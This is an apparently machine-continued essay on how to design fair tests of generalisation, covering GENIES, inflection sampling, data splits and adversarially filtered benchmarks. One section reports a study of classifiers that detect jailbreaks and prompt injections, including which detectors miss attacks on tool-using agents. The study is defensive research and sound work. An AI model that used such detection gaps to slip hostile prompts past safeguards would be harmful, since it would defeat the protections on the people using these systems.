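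By definition, nobody can test that directly. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, therefore built 69 pairs of training and test data as loose analogies, such as easy puzzles followed by hard ones. They trained versions of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, on one half of each pair and tested them on the other. To separate misgeneralisation from plain inability, they defined

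elicitation = *S* / *T*.

*S* is the test accuracy of a model trained only on the first dataset. *T* is the best accuracy achieved by training on up to 650 examples like those in the test. A second measure, differential elicitation, is (*S* − *Z*) / *T*, where *Z* is the accuracy of picking the response to which the untrained model assigns the higher probability. If *S* is 55%, *T* is 90% and *Z* is 40%, elicitation is 61% and differential elicitation is 17%.

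Elicitation should be interpreted with care. Guessing between two responses gives an *S* of 50%, so a model that had learned nothing would still score 56% on elicitation here. *T* shares a weakness with inoculation, because a model can learn quirks of the test. The researchers removed some of these quirks by measuring *T* on cleaned-up versions of the data.

At first, the 30-billion-parameter model seemed to generalise very well. After training on Python programming problems, it achieved 87% elicitation on questions about US history. It did much worse on tests designed to separate following instructions from other things that good responses have in common. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. On questions of this kind, the model tended to prefer the answer that disobeyed the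 instruction. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was to give wrong ones.

*T* was close to 100% for most of the tests, so the model could usually learn the distinction from examples. Clymer and colleagues argue that the training data did not distinguish between following instructions and resembling the helpful people in internet text. Larger models did better on the analogies that were merely difficult, but on average they did no better on those designed to expose a wrong rule.

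Their results don't fully show what the model learned instead. Across all 69 tests, it made the same choice as the untrained model 70% of the time and the right choice only 66% of the time, which suggests a preference for probable text. Yet this preference gave the right answer on only 67–78% of the training data, on average, so the training data contained plenty of evidence against it. How well this preference fitted a training set also barely predicted whether the model repeated the untrained model's mistakes. The failures may therefore reflect both ambiguous data and the model's failure to learn from some of the evidence.

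### A classifier that meets a new source of attacks

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a large gap in software meant to recognise malicious prompts in real use. These prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get a language model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that a model processes. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

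The usual check is cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier ranked about 9% of malicious-benign pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

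The practical downside is clearest in a set of ordinary business emails from the company Enron. When the training data included other Enron emails, the classifier correctly passed 99.2% of the set. When it included none, the classifier passed 82.6%, flagging about one harmless email in six as an attack.

The way the datasets were put together probably explains part of the gap. Six of them contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising a prompt's source. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two kinds. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets and found almost no change, and so does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

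### A sound warning and a poor verdict

An unsupported test can still be used to warn that a system will fail. It only has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system and have an answer key that reflects what they want. If a classifier blocks someone's email by mistake, the effect on that person is the same whether the cause was missing data or a poor algorithm. But to conclude that a learning method is bad, one has to show that it did worse than the training data allowed.

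CoinRun meets the first standard but not the second. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level and had placed the coin only to mark it. The training would have been identical, but the agent that ignored the coin would have been right, so no learning algorithm could be right in both cases. Langosco and colleagues write that failure is "unavoidable" if the learner's biases do not match what the designer intended.

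Changing the data is often a useful response to such a warning. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. No training level had a coin in the first four fifths, but the varied positions did separate the coin from the end of the level.

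Sometimes the same experiments do reveal weak learning. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent in a maze game with cheese always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small area around that corner. This variation was evidence that the corner itself was not the goal, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Fomin's results are also mixed. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that is missing from the others, in which case a low score is weak evidence about the method. But on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents that use tools, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while one based on Qwen-3.5-2B and trained on the same prompts caught none. The prompts were evidently enough for a classifier that could draw on Llama's earlier training, so missing prompts alone cannot explain why the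 Qwen classifier failed. Seven standard techniques for coping with new sources of data failed to close the overall gap. That could mean that the training prompts don't allow a classifier to distinguish the features of an attack from those of its source, or only that these techniques are too weak.

If developers can't supply the missing evidence, they have to rely on the learner's bias, so an unsupported test is a reasonable way to compare methods. Clymer and colleagues restrict generating extra training examples because doing so could remove the ambiguity that makes their tests resemble the real problem. On a benchmark of 15 of their hardest pairs, standard fine-tuning achieved a differential elicitation of 4%, against 12% for a method that looks for a suitable direction in the model's internal states, where the maximum was about 48%. Even the better method was close to guessing or worse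 on six of the pairs. The researchers had picked these pairs partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so the scores exaggerate how often it fails and somewhat favour the alternatives. When the training and test examples came from the same distribution, standard fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% against 86%, so a developer who had run only in-distribution tests would have chosen the method that generalised worse.

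## In what proportions should supported and unsupported cases be sampled?

A designer who keeps both supported and unsupported items in a test has to decide how many of each to include, and that decision can determine which model comes out ahead. Call a group of test items that share the same relation to the training data a stratum. If stratum *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the test and a model scores *s*ₖ on it, the model's overall score is

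*S* = Σ *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues write a model's expected error over a population in the same way, as an average of its errors on each group weighted by the group's size.

Suppose that model A scores 0.95 on supported items and 0.10 on unsupported ones, while model B scores 0.85 and 0.50:

| Unsupported share of the test | Model A | Model B |
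|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| 20% | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 30% | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.675 |

Model A leads by 0.10 on supported items and model B leads by 0.40 on unsupported ones, so they tie when the unsupported share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20%. A model that is better on both kinds of item leads at any mixture.

Reversals like this are common among real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and tested 15 open-weight language models. The order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sport. These strata are based on subject rather than support, but the same arithmetic applies.

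The mix of test items can also have a large effect on scores. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) sorted the items of a reading test by several properties and cut each ordering into ten test sets. The scores of 125 models had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the sets sorted by difficulty, but only 1.8 across those sorted by length. Switching to a different scoring metric made a difference of 2.8 points, so the mix of items mattered about four times as much as the metric when they were sorted by difficulty. Few designers would expect so large a gap, although some effect is unsurprising because the study measured difficulty with a language model, and other models are likely to struggle with the same items.

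### Word inflection

The best evidence on proportions and support comes from inflection, the task of changing a word's form to fit its grammatical role. A system receives a lemma (the dictionary form of a word) and a feature set (a list of grammatical labels such as "verb, past"), and it must produce the inflected form. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, sort test items by whether the lemma and the feature set each occurred in training. Suppose the training data contains only "see" with its present participle "seeing" and "sit" with its past tense "sat":

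| Test item | Lemma in training? | Feature set in training? |
|---|---|---|
| "see", past | Yes | Yes |
| "eat", past | No | Yes |
| "sit", infinitive | Yes | No |
| "run", present, third person singular | No | No |

They compared three ways of drawing training and test items from UniMorph, a database of inflected forms:

- Uniform sampling gives every form in the database the same chance. Most of the forms it picks are so rare that they never occur in the researchers' text collections.
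- Frequency-weighted sampling favours forms that are common in text or speech. It fills the training set first, so the most common forms tend to go there.
- Overlap-aware sampling keeps the share of test items with a known feature set as close to half as possible without exceeding it.

The languages were Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. Kodner and colleagues trained four systems on about 500 or 2,000 items (at most 1,000 for Swahili) and tested them on 1,000, with five random draws for each strategy. One system was a simple baseline that extracts rules for changing lemmas into inflected forms. The others were a Transformer that works letter by letter and two versions of another neural network, a transducer. With the larger training set, the averages were:

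| Sampling | Share of test with known feature set | Accuracy, known feature set | Accuracy, new feature set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 96.2% | 80.0% | 55.6% | 79.2% |
| Frequency-weighted | 95.4% | 85.9% | 23.7% | 83.8% |
| Overlap-aware | 49.9% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 60.8% |

Frequency-weighted and overlap-aware sampling gave overall scores 23 points apart, and nearly all of that gap comes from their different proportions of supported and unsupported cases. Weighting the overlap-aware accuracies on supported and unsupported cases by the frequency-weighted proportions gives an overall score of about 84%.

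English is the extreme case. With uniform sampling and the larger training set, the systems averaged 96.5%, but no English test item had a new feature set, so this score could not reveal their weakness on new feature sets. With overlap-aware sampling they averaged 55.6%, with 92.0% on known feature sets and 19.3% on new ones.

New lemmas were much less of a problem. Accuracy on known and new lemmas differed by less than 2 points on average. Goldman and colleagues had earlier found a very large drop on new lemmas and recommended keeping all training lemmas out of the test. Kodner and colleagues could not reproduce the drop, and they object that such a test would prevent any comparison of known and new lemmas. They suggest that the results may conflict because the two studies split the data or chose systems differently, or because Goldman and colleagues did not control feature sets.

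The study also contains a real example of the contrast between models A and B. With the smaller training set and overlap-aware sampling, the better transducer averaged 83.7% on known feature sets and 32.2% on new ones, while the Transformer averaged 78.1% and 36.0%. On these figures, the transducer scores higher overall until new feature sets make up about 60% of the test. The baseline, at 73.4% and 24.6%, scores below both in any mixture.

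### When a new feature set can be worked out

A feature set can be supported even if it is missing from training. In Turkish, "ev" means "house", "evler" means "houses" and "evde" means "in the house". A learner that assumes each feature has its own ending can work out "evlerde", "in the houses", without having seen any plural noun with that case ending. Turkish and Swahili are largely regular in this way.

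Spanish often packs several features into one ending. A learner who knows that "hablo" means "I speak", "habla" means "she speaks" and "habló" means "she spoke" can't work out from these that "I spoke" is "hablé". In English, a learner that has never seen a past tense can't know that regular verbs take "-ed". Kodner and colleagues accept that generalising to a new feature set is sometimes impossible in Spanish, Arabic and English.

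If the systems made use of regular endings, the drop on new feature sets should be smallest in Swahili and Turkish. With the smaller training set and overlap-aware sampling, it was not:

| Language | Known feature set | New feature set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.1% | 41.6% | 32.5 |
| Arabic | 66.1% | 31.1% | 35.0 |
| Swahili | 84.8% | 41.8% | 43.0 |
| Turkish | 84.2% | 31.4% | 52.8 |
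| Spanish | 79.9% | 21.9% | 58.0 |
| English | 88.5% | 19.0% | 69.5 |

Kodner and colleagues conclude that the systems fail to generalise even where they should be able to. Their conclusion assumes that the features in each new set appeared in training as parts of other sets, which is not certain with 500 items. But more data did not help. Averaged over the three sampling strategies, the drop in Turkish was 42 points with the smaller training set and 52 with the larger one.

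The label "new feature set" therefore covers both Turkish items, where errors count against a learner, and English items, where they often don't. An item can also lack support even when its parts are familiar. A learner may have seen both "see" and the past tense, yet nothing in "sat" or "seeing" indicates that the answer is "saw". Overlap with the training data is easy to compute, but to stratify by support, a designer has to ask how a learner could work out each answer.

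Sorting cases into supported and unsupported is harder when a large language model's training text is undisclosed. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) uses invented words, as in the "wug" test. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek inflection, has 500 expert-checked items meant to require a rule rather than memory.

### Four policies for choosing proportions

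If unsupported items make up 10% of what a system meets in use, models A and B compare as follows under four common policies:

| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| Equal shares per stratum | 0.525 | 0.675 |
| Worst stratum only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores, no total | 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.85 and 0.50 |

Sampling at natural frequencies is the right choice for predicting how often a system will be correct in use, but a rare stratum then hardly affects the overall score. In the inflection study, when the sampling did not control overlap, overall accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on known feature sets (1 means identical order) and only 0.16 with accuracy on new ones. With overlap-aware sampling, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.93, respectively.

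Natural frequencies are also hard to know, and sampling evenly from a database does not reproduce them. In millions of words of speech to children, the median Spanish verb occurs in only two of its roughly three dozen forms, whereas a database lists them all. Frequencies also differ between uses, so a mixture that suits speech to children may not suit news.

Equal shares are better for diagnosis because they give each stratum enough items for a reliable score. But the total score doesn't reflect any real use, and it depends on how finely the designer divides the data, since splitting one stratum in two doubles its weight relative to the others. In COGS, equal shares mean that structural generalisation counts for only a seventh of the total score.

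Even with equal shares of supported and unsupported cases, results can depend heavily on which sample is drawn. With the larger training set, the best and worst of the five draws differed by an average of 13 points under overlap-aware sampling, compared with about 4 under the other two strategies. This is probably because some feature sets are much harder to do without than others, so a designer should hold out several different selections.

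A worst-stratum score is suitable when failure on any one kind of input would be serious. Rolf and colleagues describe a training method based on the same idea, which minimises the largest error over all groups. However, a worst-stratum score can depend on very few test items. With uniform sampling and the smaller training set, about two of every 1,000 English test items had a new feature set, and the systems got them all wrong, so their worst-stratum score would have been 0%. The score on a very small stratum can also be too high. With the larger training set, the systems averaged 73% on German items with new feature sets when each test had about two of them, but 43% when overlap-aware sampling supplied 500.

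If one of the strata is unsupported, it will usually have the lowest score, so the ranking will depend on which model's bias happens to match the answer key.

Reporting separate scores avoids all these choices. Kodner and colleagues recommend reporting a score for every overlap type alongside the overall score, however the items were sampled. But anyone choosing a model must still decide how much each stratum matters, and a developer with a dozen scores can advertise the flattering ones. Publishing the weight given to each stratum in advance would limit such selective reporting.

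For most purposes, separate scores plus a total with stated weights seem best. A stratum's share of the items need not match its weight in the total. Suppose a test of 1,000 items has only 20 unsupported ones and the designer wants both strata to count equally. Each unsupported item must then count 25 times as much as in a plain average, and model B's total has a standard error of about 5.6 points. With 500 items in each stratum, the standard error is 1.4 points. Rolf and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where giving a small group a large weight makes estimates unstable.

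Oversampling unsupported items and then weighting them down reduces the total's precision only slightly. If the designer samples 500 supported and 500 unsupported items, then gives the unsupported ones 10% of the weight, B's total has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 for a sample that is itself 10% unsupported. Rolf and colleagues prove a general rule, which implies that the total is most precise when each stratum is sampled in proportion to *w*ₖ × *σ*ₖ, where *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of the scores within it. For model B, about 13% of the items would then be unsupported. A designer who also wants a reliable score for the unsupported stratum would include more.

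### Random, standard and deliberately biased splits

Many designers set the proportions only indirectly, by splitting an existing dataset into training and test sets. The splitting method determines how many test items are unlike anything in training, and researchers disagree about which method is best.

Many datasets have a standard split into training and test data. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested whether rankings based on such a split also hold on random ones. They retrained six programs that label each word's part of speech, all of which had claimed the best results of their time on the same split of *Wall Street Journal* text. On that split, a program called Stanford beat one called LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. Stanford was significantly better on only one of 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version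 of the text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20 splits.

Most of the other comparisons between neighbouring programs held up. Gorman and Bedrick recommend many random splits to confirm that a new system is better. Gorman's follow-up with Piotr Szymański, *Is the Best Better?* (2020), extended the comparison to 200 measurements of each program on each dataset.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) reply in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* that random splits make systems look better than they will be on new text. They compared random splits with two kinds of biased split, one that puts the longest sentences in the test set and one that makes the test set as different from the training set as possible. They then collected new data that users would expect the systems to handle, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year.

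The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that each system removed, (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *p* is the system's score and *b* the baseline's:

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Most different | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
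| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all six tasks and on a seventh task, estimating translation quality. The most-different splits were closer on average, with a mean squared error of 0.011, against 0.030 for random splits. But they were too optimistic on four of the seven tasks and too pessimistic on the other three, so a biased split does not give a safe lower limit on performance. A single task, detecting swapped words, accounts for more than half of the random splits' squared error.

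The choice of test data could also change how systems ranked. Removing one component from the part-of-speech program lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on new text from 0.927 to 0.930. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer to use several independent test sets, and to use biased splits only when those are not available.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested both methods on 19 languages. The task was to divide words into their meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s". They set aside some words as new data, split the rest either randomly or to make the two parts as different as possible, and checked whether the ranking of four systems carried over to the new words:

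| New words | Ranking carried over, random splits | Ranking carried over, biased splits |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Chosen to be different | 78.7% | 75.8% |

Random splits did slightly better in both cases. For predicting the scores themselves, the better method was the one that matched how the researchers had chosen the new words. When those words were chosen to be different, scores from biased splits were off by 0.09 on average and scores from random splits by 0.15. When the new words were a random sample, random splits were almost exactly right, which was almost inevitable because all the words in each language came from the same dataset. Liu and Dorr could not find data from other sources for these languages, so their results don't contradict what Søgaard and colleagues found on new text.

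Specifying the purpose of the evaluation resolves much of the dispute. Repeated random splits are good for checking whether one system really beats another on a given kind of data, but they are a poor guide to performance on other kinds of data, so new samples are better for that. After reviewing 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) similarly conclude in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* that the choice should depend on the purpose.

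### Putting unlikely sentences in the test set

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, train systems on likely examples and test them on unlikely ones, using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each example's text is. Common sentences are easy to collect, so a system in use will often have to generalise from them to rarer ones.

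| Task | System | Random split | Unlikely examples in test | Likely examples in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning questions into database queries | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.9% |
| Natural language inference | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 85.8% |

The last column reverses the split, so that systems train on the unlikely examples. Their accuracy was at least as high as on a random split, although the training and test sets differed as much as they did before the reversal. The distance between the two sets would therefore not have predicted the difficulty, which also depends on which set is used for training.

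Some of the unlikely examples may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Human accuracy on the inference task fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, so perhaps five of the eight points that ELECTRA lost reflect harder or faultier items rather than a weakness specific to the model.

For the database queries, Godbole and Jia made sure that every function name and other basic element in the test also occurred in training. They acknowledge that this kind of split still doesn't guarantee a fair test in Geiger and colleagues' sense, but argue that the risk of an unfair test is lower than with separately collected test data, because all the examples come from one collection process. That is plausible, but a rare construction can be missing from the likely examples.

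Their results also show how reweighting can fail as a prediction. In another version of the split, the test set had more of the hardest database queries than a random test set (25% against 16%). Godbole and Jia took T5's accuracy at each of four difficulty levels on the random split and reweighted it to match the new mix:

0.077 × 92.3% + 0.435 × 82.3% + 0.233 × 78.4% + 0.254 × 62.9% ≈ 77.2%.

T5 actually scored 64.8%, compared with 80.6% on the random split. The change in proportions explains only about 3 of the 16 points lost. T5 did worse at every level, falling from 92.3% to 81.3% even on the easiest queries, so the "easy" queries in the two tests were not equivalent. Reweighting predicts a new total only if the items within each level stay the same.

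### Reweighting does not make an item answerable

Changing the proportions alters how much unsupported items count towards the score, but the training data still doesn't determine their answers. Suppose that each unsupported item has two possible answers that fit the data equally well. An ideal learner gets every supported item right and averages 50% on the unsupported ones by guessing. Its expected overall score is therefore 1 − *u*/2, where *u* is the unsupported share, which gives 0.95 when *u* is 10% and 0.75 when it is 50%. A designer can lower even an ideal learner's score by adding unsupported items.

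The ranking can be just as arbitrary. On unsupported items with two possible answers, model A scores 0.10, which means it follows the rival rule 90% of the time, while model B scores 0.50, the score expected from guessing. If the answer key followed the rival rule, A would score 0.90 on these items and B would still score 0.50. With 30% unsupported items, A trails B overall by 0.695 to 0.745 under the original key but would lead by 0.935 to 0.745 under the rival one. The larger the unsupported share, the more the result depends on the choice of key, which cannot be justified from the training data.

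An unsupported item becomes supported only through better evidence or a stated assumption about the learner. In the inflection study's uniform samples of Turkish, when the training set grew from 500 to 2,000 items, the share of test items with a known feature set rose from 44% to 84%, and overall accuracy rose from 31.5% to 57.3%.

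## How can a fair test distribution be defined in advance?

Before running any model, benchmark designers can decide which inferences the test requires, which training evidence supports each of them, and how to generate the test items. This prevents them from searching for items that models fail and then presenting those items as a test of generalisation. It also stops critics from calling a test unfair just because a model they like did badly on it.

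A fair test needs more than items chosen in advance. Kim and Linzen chose the gaps in COGS for linguistic reasons, but researchers still disagree about the subject-phrase test, partly because nobody had explained how a learner was meant to get from the training sentences to the answers. Jabbar and colleagues propose that designers publish these "routes" from training data to answers with the benchmark. Under this proposal, generalisation is the ability to find a route from clues in the training data.

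Taken literally, the requirement that all routes lead to the same answer would rule out every task, because no training set determines a held-out answer by itself. The designer therefore also has to state which rules they assume the learner will consider.

### Which conclusions will the scores support?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a method from psychological testing. They write the principle as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*, where the measured scores *M* of a set of models *F* support a conclusion *I* only together with assumptions *A*. Their procedure has four steps:

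1. State the intended conclusion precisely.
2. List the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, and repeat the process if necessary.

A designer can take the first two steps before running any model. The weakest conclusion is that a model would do about as well on new items of the same kind. This holds if the test items are independent of the models, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. A conclusion about other benchmarks also requires scores that stay consistent across related tasks. A conclusion about an ability in general requires items that represent the ability and a metric that reflects it.

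One of their case studies closely resembles the problem of unsupported tests. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as the school grades of 15-year-olds, using a survey of 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for being laid off.

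The failure of all 160 models is weak evidence that nobody could predict these life outcomes with better data. It would show that the outcomes are unpredictable in principle only if the models came close to the best possible predictor and the survey had recorded all the relevant information. Later interviews with 40 of the children and their families revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family.

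### A worked design for a small command language

Suppose a designer wants to test whether networks trained from scratch can recombine words in simple commands. The language has four verbs ("walk", "run", "jump", "look"), two direction words ("left", "right") and two count words ("twice", "thrice"). A command is a verb followed by a direction, a count, or a direction and then a count, so there are 32 possible commands.

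Under the target rule, each verb stands for one action, a direction word puts a turn before the action, and a count word repeats everything before it. "Jump left twice" therefore means LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. To pass the test, a model must infer how to use a verb with a modifier it never had in training and how to apply a count to a phrase that already contains a direction.

The designer next states the learner's assumed bias. The learner considers only rules in which:

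- each verb always stands for the same one of the four actions;
- each direction word always stands for a left or a right turn before the action;
- each count word always means two or three repetitions, and always repeats either the whole phrase before it or just the verb's action.

This gives 4⁴ × 2² × 4² = 16,384 possible rules.

To generate the split, the designer can borrow a method from *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. List the verbs and the modifiers in a fixed order. Pair each verb with the modifier at the same place in the list and with the next one, going back to the start after the last. Those pairs are for training and the rest are for testing:

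| | left | right | twice | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| run | Test | Training | Training | Test |
| jump | Test | Test | Training | Training |
| look | Training | Test | Test | Training |

Every word occurs in exactly two training commands, and anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same split.

The designer can now check the split with a simple reference learner. It keeps every one of the 16,384 rules that fits the training data, and it answers a test item only if all the remaining rules agree. (A lookup-table learner would be no use here, because it needs to have seen each pair of verb and modifier.)

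Four rules remain consistent with the eight training commands. They agree on all eight held-out commands in the table but differ on whether "twice" and "thrice" repeat the turn as well as the action. "Walk left twice" could mean LTURN WALK LTURN WALK or LTURN WALK WALK. The same ambiguity affects all 16 commands with both a direction and a count, so this part of the test is not well-posed by Jabbar and colleagues' criterion.

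Suppose the designer repairs it by adding "walk left twice" to the training set, with its correct output. Two rules remain, and they differ only on "thrice". The designer can then write down the routes:

| Test command | Evidence in training | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| jump left | "Jump twice" and "jump thrice" show the action. "Walk left" and "look left" show the turn. | LTURN JUMP |
| look right twice | "Look left" and "look thrice" show the action. "Walk right" and "run right" show the turn. "Run twice" and "jump twice" show the number. "Walk left twice" shows that "twice" repeats the turn. | RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK |
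| run right thrice | Similar commands show the action, the turn and the number. None shows whether "thrice" repeats the turn. | RTURN RUN three times, or RTURN RUN RUN RUN |
| hop left | "Hop" never occurs. | No route |

The designer drops "hop left", which was never part of the language. The other 23 test commands form three strata: eight with one modifier, seven with a direction and "twice", and eight with a direction and "thrice". The training data supports the first two strata under the stated bias, but not the third.

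*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses a simpler check, which requires that test combinations are new but that every part and rule in them occurs in training. "Run right thrice" arguably passes this check, since the training set includes all three words and an example of a direction followed by a count. But it still has two possible answers, because the training data doesn't show that "thrice" follows the same rule as "twice".

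Existing classifications of generalisation don't settle which tests are fair either. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) recommends Hadley's levels of systematicity because they specify what a split must contain to test each level. But the paper puts the lexical and structural cases of COGS at the same level, even though the dispute over fairness mainly concerns the structural ones.

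The reference learner doesn't need all nine training commands, but the extra ones help learners with a weaker bias. For example, a learner that doesn't assume each verb stands for a single action can't tell from "jump twice" alone whether "jump" means two jumps and "twice" adds nothing. Seeing "jump thrice" paired with three jumps rules that out.

The designer should also check that no test command does the same thing as a training command. Pruthi and colleagues found this problem with sequences of string operations. Here, all 32 commands have different outputs.

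Finally, the designer sets the proportions, for example by giving each of the first two strata half of the total score and reporting the third separately. The third stratum should show how often a model follows each of the two rules. The designer then publishes the target rule, the assumed bias, the split, the routes, the reference learner's code, the weights and the number of training runs. A real test would need more words, because one mistake in the stratum of seven changes its score by about 14 percentage points. With 100 verbs, the same method gives 200 held-out commands with one modifier.

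### Generating larger splits

The pairing method handles two kinds of word at a time. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for any number of labelled attributes and applies it to images. The designer chooses a number *c* and some restricted values for each attribute. Every example with restricted values on more than *c* attributes goes into the test set.

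Suppose there are three shapes, three sizes and three colours, and the restricted values are "cube", "small" and "blue":

| *c* | Examples in the test set | Training combinations | Test combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The small blue cube | 26 | 1 |
| 1 | Anything with at least two restricted values | 20 | 7 |
| 0 | Anything with at least one restricted value | 8 | 19 |

With *c* = 2, the learner still sees small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects. With *c* = 1, it sees small objects, blue objects and cubes, but never two of these properties together. With *c* = 0, it never sees a cube, so it cannot learn what the label "cube" means.

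Camposampiero and colleagues trained over 5,000 models on six image datasets. None generalised properly with *c* = 0, and nearly all were perfect on in-distribution tests. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with *c*. On two of the datasets, most models did poorly at *c* = 1 but scored close to 100% at intermediate values above 1. Earlier studies had used different values of *c* without a common way of reporting them, which made their results hard to compare.

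The procedure also needs only one training run per model, whereas the older approach of withholding one pair of attributes at a time needs 15 runs for six attributes.

However, *c* measures how similar the test items are to the training examples, not whether the training data determines their answers. In the command language, the training data determines the answer to "look right twice" but not to "run right thrice". Yet "run right thrice" shares two words with the training command "run right", while "look right twice" shares at most one word with any training command of the same or simpler structure. Because *c* doesn't show which answers are determined, a designer still has to work out the routes.

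### Holding designers to the plan

Designers can also register their plan publicly before the models they intend to test exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an example. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing language models. On 25 March 2026 they registered it, along with criteria for choosing future models from four companies to test. They then ran it on six models released later, so they could not have adjusted the protocol to those models' results.

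Designers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can see where they did. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that language models leave out, lists its deviations in a table. The researchers had planned a structured evaluation of all 3,600 responses in the main run but carried it out for only 245. They also used pilot data they had planned to exclude and skipped one planned check of the scoring.

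### Test sets built from models' mistakes

The opposite approach is to build a test from items that existing models get wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of this approach in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn as the "adversary" to filter four English datasets, two for natural language inference (SNLI and MultiNLI, or MNLI) and two for common-sense questions.

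Their filter trains many weak classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the training examples. It removes every test item that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few items are left to remove. The researchers then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary. Under strong filters, scores on both inference datasets fell to about 35–45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

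The rankings also changed with the choice of adversary. Models dropped several places when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, except for the weakest, which had little room to fall, and no model rose. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is expected when all scores are close to chance, but this can't explain why models so consistently ranked lower under their own filters. Filtering a test this way breaks Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that test items be independent of the models.

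Filtering also favoured items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in the inference datasets, and they agreed less on the items that remained when the adversary was stronger. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter can't distinguish these cases or detect whether the training data supported the answer. Using several adversaries at once might make the rankings more stable, but Phang and colleagues note that it would not solve the problem of disagreement.

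Developers still use this approach for difficult tests of current models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Contributors had to try each question on several leading language models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for expert review. The paper describes the low initial scores, between 2.7% and 13.4%, as "partially by design". The organisers chose not to filter again when models later got some questions right, which avoided strengthening the selection further.

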